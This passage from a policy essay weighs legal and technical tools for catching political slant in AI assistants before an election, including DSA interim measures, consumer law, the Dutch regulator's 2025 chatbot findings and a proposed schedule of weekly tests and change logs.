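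DSA interim measures are harder to judge. The Commission would need initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The provider would reasonably reply that the likely shift in opinion is a small fraction of a point. Opening formal proceedings also removes national regulators' DSA powers over the same suspected breach (Commission statement in datalawgy, *DSA tracker #7*). A national regulator that asked the Commission to step in would therefore give up its own chance to act under the DSA, even if the Commission then took two years.

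There is little direct evidence that these powers have served one party, but people could easily come to suspect it. Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* reports that the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, discussing the TikTok case, said the Commission didn't care who won elections, though it would of course prefer a "European party". The remark was probably just careless, but a party that lost after the Commission ordered changes to an AI assistant would surely quote it.

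A duty of source diversity could be enforced before a campaign ends if the law stated it precisely. The Dutch court could move quickly partly because the DSA gave users a definite choice of feed. A judge could similarly check whether an assistant had used a required minimum number of newsrooms. A duty of "balance" would need expert witnesses, who would not agree on a baseline before the campaign ended. Governments could also more easily interpret such a duty in their own favour.

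Whether consumer law helps depends mainly on whether the provider has advertised the assistant as politically neutral.

The available tools also depend on the country. In Britain, the fair-ranking rule covers Google's AI features, so demoting the broadcaster without an objective reason might break it. In the United States, the DSA would not apply and a neutrality duty would probably fail on free-speech grounds, so an American authority would have to rely mainly on consumer law, outside tests and disclosure.

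### When nobody intended the slant

Now suppose the provider keeps the same sources but releases a new model eight weeks before the vote. Something in training has made the model harsher about Party A, and nobody at the company knows.

Something similar may have happened in the Netherlands. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with established online voting guides. The chatbots' top choice was one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 per cent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The authority said the bias wasn't deliberate. Its warning came eight days before the vote (TRT World, *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*).

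Detection is harder in this version of the case. Counting links wouldn't reveal the slant, because the sources haven't changed, so testers would have to compare what the answers say about each party. The change log would also be less useful, because it would record a new model but not the slant, which the provider hasn't noticed.

The DSA's risk duties would still apply, since they cover unintended effects. A false promise of neutrality could still be deceptive under consumer law, at least where the law doesn't require intent. The duty of loyalty changes more because, on Lange's account, an unnoticed fault is at first a failure of competence, and it becomes disloyal if the company learns of it and leaves it in place for its own benefit. Sending the company the test results would strengthen a later claim, because it could no longer say it didn't know.

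Undoing the slant would also be harder, because retraining a model could take longer than the campaign. The provider could restore the previous model if it has kept it, or add a corrective instruction to the system prompt, but the instruction might overcorrect, as one of Grok's did. The provider could also stop the assistant from recommending parties, which would deal with the Dutch problem but not with slanted descriptions of Party A's policies.

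The risk of government abuse increases because officials could accuse a provider of slant without identifying anything it did. The Dutch government was cautious. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had talked to AI companies about their responsibilities in elections. A ministry note on berthub.eu says the government has no role in or influence over voting aids, including those made with AI. This restraint makes abuse less likely, but it left voters with a warning and no guarantee that the problem would be fixed.

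### Combining the tools and choosing an order

Outside tests and a change log are the most useful pair, because the tests can show that answers have changed and the log can show what the provider altered on that date. If the log has no entry for a change of sources, the authority can pursue the provider for the omission, which is much easier to prove than a political slant. An archive of old models and settings would help if the change was accidental, because the provider could return to an earlier version while it looked for the cause.

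Competition remedies can't help within eight weeks, but they could make the next election less dependent on one provider.

An authority with only a few staff could adopt the tools in this order:

1. **Start weekly tests.** Twenty questions, put 100 times each to five assistants, would produce 10,000 answers a week, and software could sort most of them. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would flag about five of the 100 comparisons every week. If staff investigated only results that appeared again in two fresh samples, they would get roughly one false alarm in 80 weeks, provided that they had a long baseline.
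2. **Settle the procedure before a campaign.** The authority should publish how large a change will count, how long a provider has to reply and when the findings will appear. In the invented case, it could detect the change by day 7, repeat the tests by day 10, hear from the provider by day 14 and publish on day 15, with 41 days left. A fixed timetable also makes it harder for a minister to delay or hurry a finding.
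3. **Prepare existing legal claims.** Staff can collect each provider's public promises of neutrality and draft a request for interim measures in advance. Researchers who may need a court's help should ask for data at least four months before the vote, since the Hungarian request took 104 days from application to ruling.
4. **Ask the legislature for a change log, a month's notice and an archive.** With that notice period, the provider would have had to announce its new source settings twelve weeks before the vote.
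5. **Use yearly audits to follow up.** Auditors could concentrate on the subjects where the weekly tests had found changes.

The authority could leave market remedies to competition officials and leave a public search index or assistant to bodies with the money to run one. It should consider a neutrality duty only if the other measures have failed, because that duty gives a government the most control over what assistants tell voters.
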